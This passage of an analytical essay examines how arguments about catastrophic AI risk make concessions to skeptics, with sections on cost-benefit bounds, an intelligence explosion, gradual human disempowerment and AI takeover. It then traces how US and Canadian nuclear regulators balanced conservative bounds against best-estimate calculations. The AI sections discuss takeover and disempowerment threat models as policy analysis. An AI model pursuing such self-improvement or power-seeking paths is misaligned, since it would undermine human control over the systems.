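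This matters less than it might seem, because the four steps use the reduction of 0.1 points, not the 17%. For that reduction, they offer only a plausibility argument, asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. On their figures, the measures would pay for themselves with a reduction of only 0.062 points. But if the measures could remove no more than a twentieth of the risk, the risk would have to be at least 1.2% per decade for the measures to pay for themselves. A skeptic who thinks it is 0.05% must reject the calculation, because no policy can remove more risk than there is.

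Shulman and Thornley itemize about $320 billion in costs, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Somebody who thinks AI is harmless could accept nearly the whole program just to prevent pandemics. But the AI portion would be easy to justify separately, because at the same value per life, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

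The paper's preferred estimate of the reduction is 0.5 points rather than 0.1, which by itself raises the ratio of benefits to costs above five. Adding the government's main value of a life ($11.8 million) and a discount rate of 3% raises the ratio above 20.

One of their examples is a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They describe it as too expensive for the United States alone on their conservative figures. With the higher value of life and lower discount rate, the same reduction is worth about $1.6 trillion, which is more than the measure costs.

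The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also gives no weight to future generations. In his model, if s is the best share of national income to spend on reducing the risk, then s/(1 − s) is the product of three numbers. The first is how strongly the risk responds to spending, which he puts at 0.01 or more: if everybody spends 1% more, the risk falls by at least 0.01%. The second is the risk itself, for which he uses 1%. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, at least 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying "these lower bounds", as he calls them, gives

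s/(1 − s) ≥ 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Of the three, the 1% risk is the doubtful one. Jones introduces it as a "reasonable benchmark", and in his simulations he lets the risk vary between 0% and 2%. The results spread widely:

| Calculation by Jones | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Product of the three "lower bounds" | about 1.8% |
| Full model, 1% risk | 15.8% |
| Full model, 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
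| Mean of 10 million simulations | 8.1% |
| One third of the simulations | 0% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. A figure that is too high in a third of Jones's simulations can't be a lower bound, even though it is less than a quarter of their mean. Jones reports all of this, but people who repeat his result will usually pick one number. The economist Joshua Gans, who doubts that AI will kill us, did so in *I think we will be ok*, where he reported that on Jones's analysis we should "probably spend 5% of GDP". Jones had written that 5% could be justified, depending on how effective the spending was.

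### A halt in training and no self-improvement

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that we should expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once AI can replace human researchers. Institutions would then have very little time to deal with new weapons, new ways to seize power and much else.

Skeptics often reply that AI companies will run out of electricity or chips, or that AI won't be able to improve itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario grants a good deal of this. Suppose that by the time AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, training runs can't get any larger. Suppose also that AI never sets off a *software feedback loop*, in which better AI writes better software for AI and so on, and that other improvements slow by about 30%. The total amount of research that AI can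 do would still grow fivefold each year. More efficient software would contribute a factor of 2.5, and additional computers for running AI a factor of 2. Over ten years this gives

5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million.

By their model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because laboratory experiments and equipment would slow things down. The conservative scenario exceeds even that by a factor of 1,000. (In another passage they give the growth under similar assumptions as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table, but the argument works with the smaller number.)

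They concede less about hardware than it may appear. A summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, says that the conclusion holds "even if scaling of compute completely stops in the near term". In the conservative scenario only the training runs stop growing. The computing power for running AI still increases 1,000-fold. If that stopped too, only the software improvements would remain:

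2.5¹⁰ ≈ 9,500.

This is slightly less than the 10,000-fold growth they require, so a complete halt would use up the entire margin.

A skeptic could also object that AI research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments, and that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses this objection as it applies to the feedback loop, which the conservative scenario already leaves out. But if the objection is right, a halt in hardware growth would also slow software improvement. If software improved by a factor of 2 a year instead of 2.5, it alone would give about 1,000-fold growth in a decade, which meets the basic requirement of 600 but falls well short of 10,000.

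The argument also depends on when the halt comes, which MacAskill and Moorhouse place at the moment AI matches human researchers. If the halt came several years earlier, AI might never reach that level, and the ten years of growth would not begin. They don't concede an earlier halt, and a skeptic who expects AI to remain a useful tool will reject the argument here. They think it "fairly likely" that AI will match the best human researchers within the next decade or two, based on how fast AI was improving on tests of science and programming.

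*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that a century of progress in a decade, or far more, is more likely than not, and it gives a feedback loop of AI improving AI a roughly even chance. Its conservative scenario leaves out the loop to accommodate readers who think it is a fantasy. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes that skeptical view, describing the intelligence explosion as a hypothesis that has gone sixty years without empirical support and pointing out that human teams designed each of the recent advances. Even if all this were true, it would not affect the conservative scenario, which does not include the feedback loop.

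Later events have made some of these concessions less necessary. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, describes the progress of the last few years as rapid and largely steady, so an author no longer has to grant that the slowdown many skeptics expected has begun. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion, and says leading companies aim to automate AI research. An author now has less reason to assume there will be no feedback loop. But it is still uncertain whether such a loop would keep going, so an argument that works without one will reach more people.

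### Gradual change and stalled progress

Another common objection is that takeover stories depend on a sudden leap in ability or a conspiracy among machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) assumes neither. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. As AI replaces workers, a smaller share of income goes to ordinary people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to influence the rules. Over time, humans could lose the ability to influence their own future, and perhaps to feed themselves.

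Kulveit and colleagues call the risk from the gradual route "substantial" but do not put a number on it, so there is no lower bound to check. Any lower bound for the gradual route would also hold for the total risk, since sudden takeover could only add to it. They present the gradual route as an alternative that deserves attention of its own, but an audience might easily conclude, wrongly, that they expect it rather than sudden takeover.

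Kulveit and colleagues also don't grant that progress will stop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption. The criticism is fair, because their scenario requires AI to become cheaper and better than people at almost every kind of mental work, however long that takes. A skeptic can also reply that decades of gradual change would give voters time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would lose political and economic influence along the way, just when they needed it.

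*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) briefly considers a complete stall in AI progress. It grants that the worst predicted cyberattacks might then never happen, but argues that existing and near-future systems already strain computer defenses. This is the safest kind of concession to make, at least for the systems that already exist, because a halt in progress would not take away what attackers can do today. However, the argument supports a much smaller conclusion, because strained defenses justify spending money on security but are far less serious than human extinction.

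### What remains in dispute

An author who grants a skeptic's assumption leaves the skeptic with fewer premises to attack. Most of the remaining disagreement with Karnofsky is about whether AI systems would turn on people at all, and with MacAskill and Moorhouse it is about whether AI will ever match human researchers. Chappell wrote his argument partly to narrow down the disagreement. He often couldn't tell whether philosophers who dismissed AI risk thought it was tiny or thought it should be ignored even if it wasn't, so he ended by asking them which premise they rejected. fergusq answered that the risk is tiny and that the proposed remedies wouldn't work anyway. The exchange made their disagreement much clearer, though neither changed position.

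An argument can also avoid a disputed assumption by leaving the question open. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* makes a case for concern that does not assume that AI has goals, or that it will improve quickly or slowly. This differs from granting that progress will be slow, because the argument is meant to work either way. It also gives listeners no reason to think that the author expects slow progress.

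None of these methods shows an audience what the author believes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, says that "even a 10% chance of human extinction" should be enough to make world leaders act. That sentence gives a threshold for action, and someone whose own estimate is 10% or 90% could write it. Karnofsky's post likewise gives no probability of takeover. Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by making their case with 0.1 percentage points and soon afterward giving 0.5 as their better estimate. A skeptic can check the argument using the lower number and still learn that Shulman and Thornley think the measures would do five times as much good.

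## How nuclear regulators moved from conservative rules to best estimates

Nuclear engineers have long had to choose between giving a bound and giving an estimate, and US law once dictated which. The dispute centered on a hypothetical accident in which a large pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core escapes. The question was whether the emergency cooling system would get enough water back into the core before the fuel overheated.

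A reactor core contains thousands of fuel rods, each a stack of uranium oxide pellets inside *cladding*, a thin tube of zirconium alloy. If the core loses its water, the chain reaction stops almost at once, but the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat (decay heat), so the rods get hotter. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and makes the cladding brittle. Brittle cladding can shatter and drop the fuel into a heap that is hard to cool.

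The US rule on this accident, 10 CFR 50.46, therefore limits how hot the cladding may get. The current text, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), limits the calculated peak temperature to 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the reaction with steam must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that it would if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The plant's owner has to calculate the temperature because measuring it would require breaking the main pipe of a working power station.

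### The 1974 rule

*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) reports that the government held long public hearings in 1973 and put the rule into force in January 1974. Regulators had relied on experience with early, small reactors, but according to *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US*, that experience did not carry over to the much larger plants that companies were building by then. The government required pessimistic calculations of the accident because nobody could calculate it accurately.

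The rule did this through an annex, Appendix K, which prescribes how to do the calculation. NRC staff (the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces the rule) count about 40 required and acceptable features in it. The current text, in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, still includes these:

- The reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for errors in the instruments.
- Fission products give off 1.2 times the decay heat listed in a draft standard from 1971, which the analyst must read off as if the reactor had been running forever.
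- Zirconium reacts with steam at the rate given by the Baker-Just equation, published in 1962, and the steam never runs short.
- Once part of a rod gets too hot for ordinary boiling to cool it, ordinary boiling may not resume there while the coolant is still escaping. This holds even if the analyst's own calculation shows that it would.

The analysis must include a clean break of the largest pipe, which is already a severe accident, and must also assume the most damaging single failure of the emergency equipment.

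The NRC later looked for the reason the 1974 rule had plants assume 2% extra power and found no explicit basis for the figure in the rule's records, according to *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* from NEI, the industry's trade association. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) lets plants assume less extra power if they show that the smaller margin still covers the error in their power measurements.

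An Appendix K result is an upper bound, and engineers at the time knew it was a poor guide to what would happen. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* describes a calculation by the reactor maker Combustion Engineering. The paper calls the licensing model "inappropriate to indicate the actual anticipated results" of a pipe break and says that nobody had quantified how conservative the model was.

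### The size of the hidden margin

Experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s began to supply one. The most realistic took place at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho where researchers deliberately caused coolant accidents. According to an NRC record, one test, L2-3, ran at 36.7 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of the heat output of a large commercial reactor.

NRC documents report that the cladding stayed well below the licensing limit in LOFT's large-break tests. The researchers also saw for the first time that, while the coolant was still rushing out, water sharply cooled the cladding and carried off much of the heat stored in the fuel. Appendix K does not let an analyst count a return to ordinary boiling at this stage, so a licensing calculation would have left out much of this cooling.

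Boyack and colleagues cite an early computer study that estimated the margin in degrees. The analysts began with a calculation under licensing assumptions, then replaced five of the conservative assumptions, one after another. These covered the steam reaction, decay heat, the loss of emergency water through the break, and two aspects of how water behaves above the core. Together, the changes lowered the peak temperature during refilling by about 700°F (390°C) but hardly affected the earlier peak, which occurred while the coolant was escaping.

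So a plant with a calculated temperature of 2,100°F under the rule might have had one near 1,400°F without those five assumptions. The study can't show exactly how much each assumption contributed, because that depends on the order in which the analyst removes them. For example, the steam reaction speeds up steeply with temperature, so it adds less heat if the analyst has already lowered the decay heat. The 700°F is also the difference between two calculations for one case, and other plants could have had larger or smaller margins.

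LOFT's small size also left doubt, since water and steam may behave differently in a full-size reactor. One worry was that escaping steam would sweep the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core. By 1988 researchers had completed one full-scale test of this, which showed more margin than the small-scale tests had suggested. NRC's *Compendium of ECCS (Emergency Core Cooling Systems) research for realistic LOCA* concludes that analysts could by then estimate the system's performance realistically and quantify the uncertainty.

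### The 1988 revision

The NRC changed the rule in September 1988. It kept the 2,200°F limit and the other limits, but gave plant owners a choice. They could keep using Appendix K, or use a realistic model if they estimated its uncertainty and showed "a high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. In its Federal Register explanation (1988), the agency accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. The second option is called *best estimate plus uncertainty*.

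The industry already had some experience with realistic methods. The NRC had accepted a partly realistic approach since 1983, as long as the final model also satisfied Appendix K, and in 1985 it licensed a General Electric method for boiling-water reactors.

Money was one motive for the change. The agency estimated that a plant able to raise its power by 5% would save between $18 million and $127 million on replacement energy over time. But it also argued that pessimistic assumptions about pipe breaks could make other accidents harder to prevent. Neutrons from the core slowly embrittle the steel vessel around it, and a brittle vessel might crack if cold water suddenly entered it under pressure. Designers can protect the vessel wall by shifting power away from the edge of the core, but this makes the hottest rods hotter, and the old calculation allowed little increase in their temperature.

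The NRC also gave a safety reason for the change. Appendix K did not show what would actually happen in an accident, so people who relied on it might design the cooling system badly or write poor operating procedures. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the agency had already asked companies for more realistic models of small breaks, which are more likely than large ones.

One critic wrote that the change was illegal because it rested only on cost savings, and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC answered that the conservatisms had served the public well in 1974, when uncertainty was great, but that research had since shown them to be far larger than necessary. It argued that keeping them would use resources that could improve safety elsewhere.

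This reply is reasonable, but the agency had no figure for the safety benefit, which it called substantial and difficult to quantify. It conceded in the same document that the net effect on safety would vary from plant to plant, since some owners might use the new margin to reduce their emergency equipment. It also said that large breaks were so improbable that the choice of method would have little effect on public risk. If so, neither rule would do the public much harm, and the case for change rests mostly on cost and on the value of knowing how a plant would behave.

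Of the 21 commenters who addressed whether to keep Appendix K, 17 wanted to keep it indefinitely. Several pointed out that a realistic analysis costs money and that some plants had nothing to gain from one. The NRC agreed, so a plant with plenty of room under the limit could keep using the cruder Appendix K method.

### The CSAU method

An owner who chose the realistic option needed a defensible way to state the uncertainty. The NRC and its contractors developed one, which they named *code scaling, applicability and uncertainty* (CSAU). A "code" here is a computer program that simulates the plant. Boyack and colleagues set out 14 steps:

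1. Specify the accident, because a program may handle one kind well and another badly.
2. Select the plant.
3. List the physical processes that occur in the accident and rank them by their effect on the result.
4. Freeze the program at one version, so that later changes can't quietly alter the conclusions.
5. Assemble its documentation, including the source and accuracy of the formulas it uses.
6. Compare what the accident demands with what the program can do, and decide whether the program is suitable.
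7. Choose experiments to check it against, some on single processes and some on whole systems.
8. Decide how finely to divide the plant into cells for the calculation, and divide the experiments in the same way.
9. Simulate the experiments and measure the program's errors, separating its average error (bias) from the scatter around it.
10. Work out how the errors change with the size of the equipment.
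11. Estimate the uncertainty about the plant's condition when the accident begins, such as the state of its fuel.
12. Vary each important quantity in the plant model to see how much the peak temperature changes.
13. Combine the biases and uncertainties into a mean and a 95% value, and justify the method of combining them.
14. State the total uncertainty.

Much of this procedure is meant to stop analysts from fooling themselves. For example, if analysts could divide the plant into coarser sections than the experiments, they might report the accuracy measured with one model alongside a temperature calculated with another. Step 9 matters because bias and scatter need different treatment. If a program's temperatures are on average 50°F too low, the analyst should add 50°F to its result. Widening the error band instead would leave its center 50°F too low.

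Step 3 is harder to check. Nobody can study every process in the accident, so the team that first demonstrated CSAU used expert opinion to rank them. If the experts overlook a process or rank it too low, the total omits its uncertainty. The final error band is then too narrow, and the later calculations don't reveal the mistake.

The team applied the method to a large break in a common type of Westinghouse reactor. Two groups of reviewers were generally favorable, although some doubted that a complete demonstration, including small breaks, could succeed. The NRC went ahead anyway because owners were free to develop their own methods. Westinghouse developed a realistic method, which the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory reviewed for the NRC.

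### Why 59 runs are enough

CSAU doesn't specify how to combine the uncertainties in step 13. *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the “Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty” Methodologies* (Mendizábal and Pelayo, 2008) describes the method that had become most popular. The analyst draws a random value for every uncertain input, runs the program once, and repeats this many times. A result from the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of runs needed.

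Suppose we want a temperature that is at least as high as the 95th percentile of the program's possible results. A single random run has a 95% chance of falling below that percentile. If the runs are independent, the chance that all N of them fall below it is 0.95ᴺ, so the chance that the largest lies above it is

1 − 0.95ᴺ.

We want this to be at least 95%. With 58 runs it is 0.949, which just misses. With 59 runs it is

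1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.9515.

The analyst can therefore take the highest of 59 temperatures and say, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the possible results lie below it. Engineers write this as "95/95". One figure is the share of possible results that the bound must cover, and the other is how often the procedure produces a bound that covers that much.

The formula works for any continuous distribution, even a very lopsided one, and the number of runs doesn't depend on how many uncertain inputs the program has. But the largest of 59 results is often much higher than it needs to be. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, compares this method with two alternatives that use more runs. The percentages below follow from the same reasoning as the formula.

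| Runs | Temperature used as the bound | Chance that it is above the 95th percentile | Chance that it is above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 95.2% | 45% |
| 93 | Second highest | 95.0% | 24% |
| 124 | Third highest | 95.0% | 13% |

All three satisfy the 95/95 standard. An owner who does 124 runs is less likely to get a needlessly high figure, which could matter a lot if the plant is close to the limit.

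Suppose the Appendix K calculation for a plant gives 2,150°F, which is 50°F below the limit, while 59 runs of the realistic program give a median of 1,450°F and a maximum of 1,790°F. A reader who sees only the Appendix K result learns that the plant passes, but can't tell whether the actual margin is small or large. The realistic results give a typical value and a high value with a stated statistical meaning, and they show that the high value is 410°F below the limit. Engineers can also check which inputs the hottest runs had in common to learn what to measure better.

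Even the 1,450°F figure describes a deliberately severe accident, not an ordinary pipe break. Mendizábal and Pelayo call the names of the two methods "a little misleading" because both start from such an accident. Realistic analyses still assume extra equipment failures, for instance. A reader who takes the best estimate for the expected case will therefore still be too pessimistic.

Wilks' formula also covers only the error that comes from using a limited number of runs. If the program omits an important process, or the analyst has made an input's range too narrow, 59 runs will give a high-confidence bound on the wrong quantity, and adding more runs won't correct it.

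### The case for keeping conservative rules

A prescribed calculation is easier to carry out and check than a realistic one. In 1988 the NRC expected to spend about one staff year reviewing each realistic model. An Appendix K reviewer can instead check whether the analyst used 1.2 times the standard decay heat. Fixed assumptions also suit poorly understood subjects. To state a 95th percentile, an analyst needs a distribution for each important input, and without good data that distribution is a guess. Engineers in 1974 had too little data for a 95th percentile to mean much.

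Conservative rules are also harder to game. Suppose an owner secretly does two sets of 59 runs and submits the one with the lower maximum. The chance that the submitted figure falls below the 95th percentile rises from just under 5% to 9.5%, and with five sets it reaches 22%. Regulators can prevent this by making owners fix the number of runs and the random draws in advance. The many judgments that go into the input ranges are harder to police. Mendizábal Sanz notes that a regulator may see an advantage in the less efficient statistical methods, because they add safety margin.

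A large margin can also cover mistakes that nobody has found yet. The 1974 rule was designed to be pessimistic, but later research showed that one of the formulas it accepted was optimistic in some conditions. The formula, by Dougall and Rohsenow, calculates how quickly steam and water carry heat away from very hot rods. In those conditions it overstates the cooling, so the calculated rod temperatures are too low.

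The NRC removed the formula from its list but let owners keep using it in models that it had already approved. Comparisons with realistic computer programs had shown that those models were still very conservative overall. The permission ends when an owner changes a model in ways that lower its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, because the remaining margin might then be too small to cover the formula's error.

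This episode supports both sides. The margin protected against an unknown error, as its defenders would hope. But without realistic programs to show that the margin was large enough, the NRC would have had to guess. The episode also shows that an analyst cannot safely assume that each part of a calculation is conservative.

The pessimistic assumption sometimes depends on the question. An engineer checking whether the containment building will burst should assume a high pressure inside it, but one checking whether the core will refill with water should assume a low pressure, because thin steam takes up more room and holds the water back. For the refill question, Appendix K therefore requires analysts not to overstate the containment pressure. It also requires them to assume that the coolant pumps' rotors are locked if that gives the highest cladding temperature, and free-running otherwise,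 so they have to calculate both cases to find out which is worse.

The NRC took a similar view of errors in approved models. Some companies wanted to report only the large errors that had made a plant look safer than it was. The agency required them to report errors in both directions, since a large error of either kind casts doubt on the whole model. It also didn't let errors cancel out. A correction that raises the calculated peak temperature by 40°F and another that lowers it by 40°F count as 80°F, above the 50°F threshold for reporting within 30 days.

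A pessimistic calculation also doesn't help if the limit is too lenient. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed new limits after researchers found more ways that cladding becomes brittle during a pipe break. The July 2026 text of the rule still has the old limits. Mark Leyse, a private petitioner, challenged the temperature limit and the approved models, citing experiments that damaged whole assemblies of rods, but the NRC rejected his petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*.

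The case for realistic calculation is strong where good experiments exist, as they did for large pipe breaks by 1988. It is weaker for a new kind of reactor with little operating history, where the uncertainty band may be so wide, or depend so much on guesswork, that a regulator can rely more on a simple pessimistic assumption.

### Practice in 2026

US plants can still use either Appendix K or a realistic model to analyze pipe breaks. The NRC is now rewriting many of its other rules. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the agency to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", and in July 2026 it published a broad proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, said when announcing the proposal that it removes rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism.

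The draft guidance does not abandon conservative calculation, however. Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's panel of expert advisers, describes how it sorts accidents by the frequency of the event that starts them:

- If the event happens at least once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, analysts use the traditional conservative methods.
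- If it happens less often than that, but at least once in a million years, they use best-estimate methods and evaluate the main uncertainties.
- If it is rarer still, they usually don't have to analyze it.

The upper end of a 95% confidence range for an event's frequency determines its category, so even the decision to calculate realistically depends on a conservative figure. An event whose frequency is very uncertain may therefore get the stricter treatment.

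The proposal would also let owners change some calculation methods without asking the NRC first, if they have an approved way of testing their models and measuring the uncertainty. This would give them more of the freedom that makes realistic methods harder to police. The committee supports the proposal overall and welcomes a justified reduction in excessive conservatism, but it warns that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally create new safety problems. The first major reactor rule the agency completed under the order is much narrower. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the rule lets applicants for commercial licenses use test data and analyses from government demonstration reactors.

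The committee is also concerned about a number that the proposal would use to decide how sturdy a plant has to be. Analysts get this number by calculating the radiation dose at the edge of the site as if the safety equipment had failed on a wide scale. The committee calls it "merely a metric calculated under unrealistic conditions" and worries that the public will see a large dose and think small reactors are more dangerous than people had said.

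## How conservative nuclear analyses came to be read as predictions

The advisory committee's worry about a large published dose has precedents. Since the 1950s, nuclear analysts have calculated the results of accident scenarios deliberately chosen to be extreme, and other people have sometimes mistaken those results for forecasts. In Ontario, specialists themselves made this mistake.

### Ontario Hydro's steam assumption

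Ontario Hydro, then the province's electricity company, ran reactors that hold their fuel in horizontal pressure tubes. The tubes run through a tank of heavy water called the moderator, separate from the water that cools the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, an emergency system injects cold water into the tubes. In 1976 the Canadian regulator asked the company to confirm by analysis that this system would work. According to Luxat's *Safety Analysis Technology* (2000), the company could not do so convincingly. Its computer programs treated steam and water as a uniform mixture moving at a single speed, and its engineers had trouble showing that results from small test rigs applied to a full-size reactor.

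One kind of break looked especially bad. Calculations suggested that it would nearly stop the coolant in part of the core, so the tubes would heat up while still under pressure and swell.

In 1980 the company stopped trying to predict how well the injected water would cool the fuel. Under its new "limit consequence" method, engineers assumed that only a small, steady flow of very hot steam, between 25 and 100 grams per second, passed through the affected tubes. They had varied the flow and found that this range did the most damage. Less steam would produce less heat by reacting with the hot zirconium, and much more steam would carry the heat away. They reasoned that if the plant could survive these conditions, nobody needed to analyze milder, more realistic cases.

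The method worked as a bounding argument. In the calculations, tubes across the core swelled or sagged, but they then passed their heat to the moderator, and the fuel stayed coolable. The company used the method to license the Pickering B, Bruce B and Darlington stations. It also ran useful experiments on how cool the moderator had to be to protect the tubes.

The engineers assumed much the same flow of steam whether or not the emergency injection worked, so the calculated consequences were almost the same in both cases. The analysis therefore couldn't show what the emergency system contributed, which was what the regulator had asked about.

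A large pipe break is a *design-basis accident*, one that a plant must be able to withstand. Ontario's analysis of such a break included slumping fuel and large amounts of hydrogen, which analysts in other countries expected only in much rarer accidents. Over time, Luxat writes, the method took on "its own 'reality'". Many people thought its assumptions described the more probable course of events, and concluded that the plants had small safety margins. The regulator was also dissatisfied with the method because it considered it speculative.

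In 1986 the company began a realistic analysis with a better computer program and years of new experimental data. It sent the regulator the first results, for a Darlington reactor, in 1993. They differed from the earlier picture in several ways:

- Coolant rushing toward the break cooled the fuel effectively in the first moments.
- The motionless coolant was mostly an artifact of the old model, which represented all the tubes in part of the core by a single average tube. If water flows strongly forward in some tubes and backward in others, the average is close to zero even though the water in each tube is moving.
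- Low flow could not last, because steam formed at the pumps' inlets and weakened them, which upset the balance that had held the water still.
- The emergency injection restored good cooling, and its exact timing mattered little.

Before the company could consolidate these results, it discovered that a large break at Bruce or Darlington would shift the fuel inside the tubes and briefly raise the reactor's power before shutdown, making the accident worse. The company cut the Bruce reactors to 60% of full power until it could compensate for this, and its analysts went back to bounding calculations.

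Later experiments suggested that the analysts had allowed too little for another source of error. They raised the allowance in steps, and each time they tightened the plant's operating limits enough for the result to pass. This method puts the result at the edge of the acceptable range, so the margin looks small regardless of its actual size.

Luxat was a manager at Ontario Power Generation, Ontario Hydro's successor, which was preparing for competition in the electricity market. He says openly that the company wanted a realistic method in order to "re-establish" its safety margins. His account of what other people believed is an insider's impression, not based on a survey. The 1993 findings are stronger evidence because they identify a specific error in the old model. But the shifting fuel shows why a regulator might hesitate to accept a large margin as soon as a realistic calculation reveals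 one. Some people who seemed to mistake the bound for reality may simply have been unconvinced by the realistic method.

### How an assumption loses its label

Luxat says little about how colleagues come to believe an assumption made for a calculation. The Safety Case Forum's guide illustrates this process with an example. A ventilation system cools a store of self-heating packages of radioactive material. Safety analysts ask specialists whether the packages would release material if the ventilation failed. Four weeks later, the specialists reply that they can't prove a release is impossible.

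Because they are short of time, the analysts assume that a release happens. After several more weeks, they conclude that the store needs another fan with its own electricity supply, restrictions on maintenance, and a new emergency procedure that staff must practice every year. Nobody goes back to the specialists until then. The specialists had spent little time on the question, had left out heat conduction, and had assumed that the temperature would keep rising and that nobody would restore the ventilation. A better calculation shows that no release could reasonably occur.

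Each step was defensible at the time. But the people at the end of the chain received the conclusion without the doubts, so "we can't rule it out" became "assume it happens", and then a reason to buy equipment. The guide notes that authors sometimes don't say clearly that they used a conservative assumption. A manager who sees a dose of 60 mSv then can't tell whether the best estimate is a quarter of that or a thousandth, and the guide has examples of both.

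At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel moving up a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep people out whenever the radiation was high. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working properly, but the real radiation was too weak to trigger it.

The guide warns that such an event can bring the whole process "into disrepute". This harm differs from the one in Ontario, where people believed the extreme figure. Staff who have watched the door open may instead disbelieve the next warning, even if it is accurate. Sometimes nobody seems to have believed the figure to begin with. Engineers at another old building had not confirmed that its roof would hold if the ventilation pulled too hard on it, yet nobody limited how many people could work on the roof.

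Treating a bound as the normal case can also create a hazard. Designers of a tank for self-heating radioactive liquid gave it four cooling coils to handle the highest possible heat. In practice the liquid got too cold, so operators shut off two coils. A later review found that liquid could have leaked into an unused coil and flowed out past the shielding when someone turned the coil back on.

### The 1957 accident study and its unpublished update

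In 1957 the US Congress was deciding whether the government should help insure nuclear plants. It asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote the AEC's answer, *Theoretical possibilities and consequences of major accidents in large nuclear power plants* (1957), which became known as WASH-740.

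WASH-740 assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat and, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), located 30 miles upwind of a major city. For the worst of its three cases, a large release of radioactive material under very unfavorable conditions, it calculated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The scientists guessed that each reactor's yearly chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992). The report's subtitle called such accidents "theoretically possible but highly improbable".

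Congress does not seem to have read the study's worst case as a forecast. Walker reports that the study had little effect on the debate. The government's share of the insurance was $500 million, a rather arbitrary compromise that a committee's staff director had proposed.

The trouble came with an update that Congress requested in 1964. Kenneth Downes, who led the work at Brookhaven, understood the task as finding "the most pessimistic" accident "that cannot be shown false". Reactors had also become much larger. His team assumed that the core of a 1,000-megawatt plant melted, that all the safety equipment failed, and that a large hole opened in the containment building. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. Brookhaven soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because the numbers were very uncertain and sure to cause alarm, but it still estimated $17 billion in damage.

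The AEC needed an alarming figure because, if the safety equipment worked, an accident would do so little harm outside the plant that Congress might see no reason to renew the insurance law. But officials were also afraid of such a figure, because they expected opponents of nuclear power, above all the coal industry, to publicize the worst case and ignore its improbability.

The obvious remedy was to publish a probability next to the death toll. The AEC hired Planning Research Corporation, whose analysts had data from 1,500 reactor-years of operation. They were 95% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor. That matches the standard calculation for an event that has not yet happened. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰, and this equals 5% when

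p ≈ 0.002, or one in 500.

With so little data, even a perfectly safe kind of reactor would have received the same upper bound of one major accident in 500 per reactor per year. The analysts thought the true chance was smaller. But the figure could not reassure anyone, because it would allow two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors, as Wellock points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, gave chances as low as one in 10 million billion. The AEC's regulatory staff found both estimates useless.

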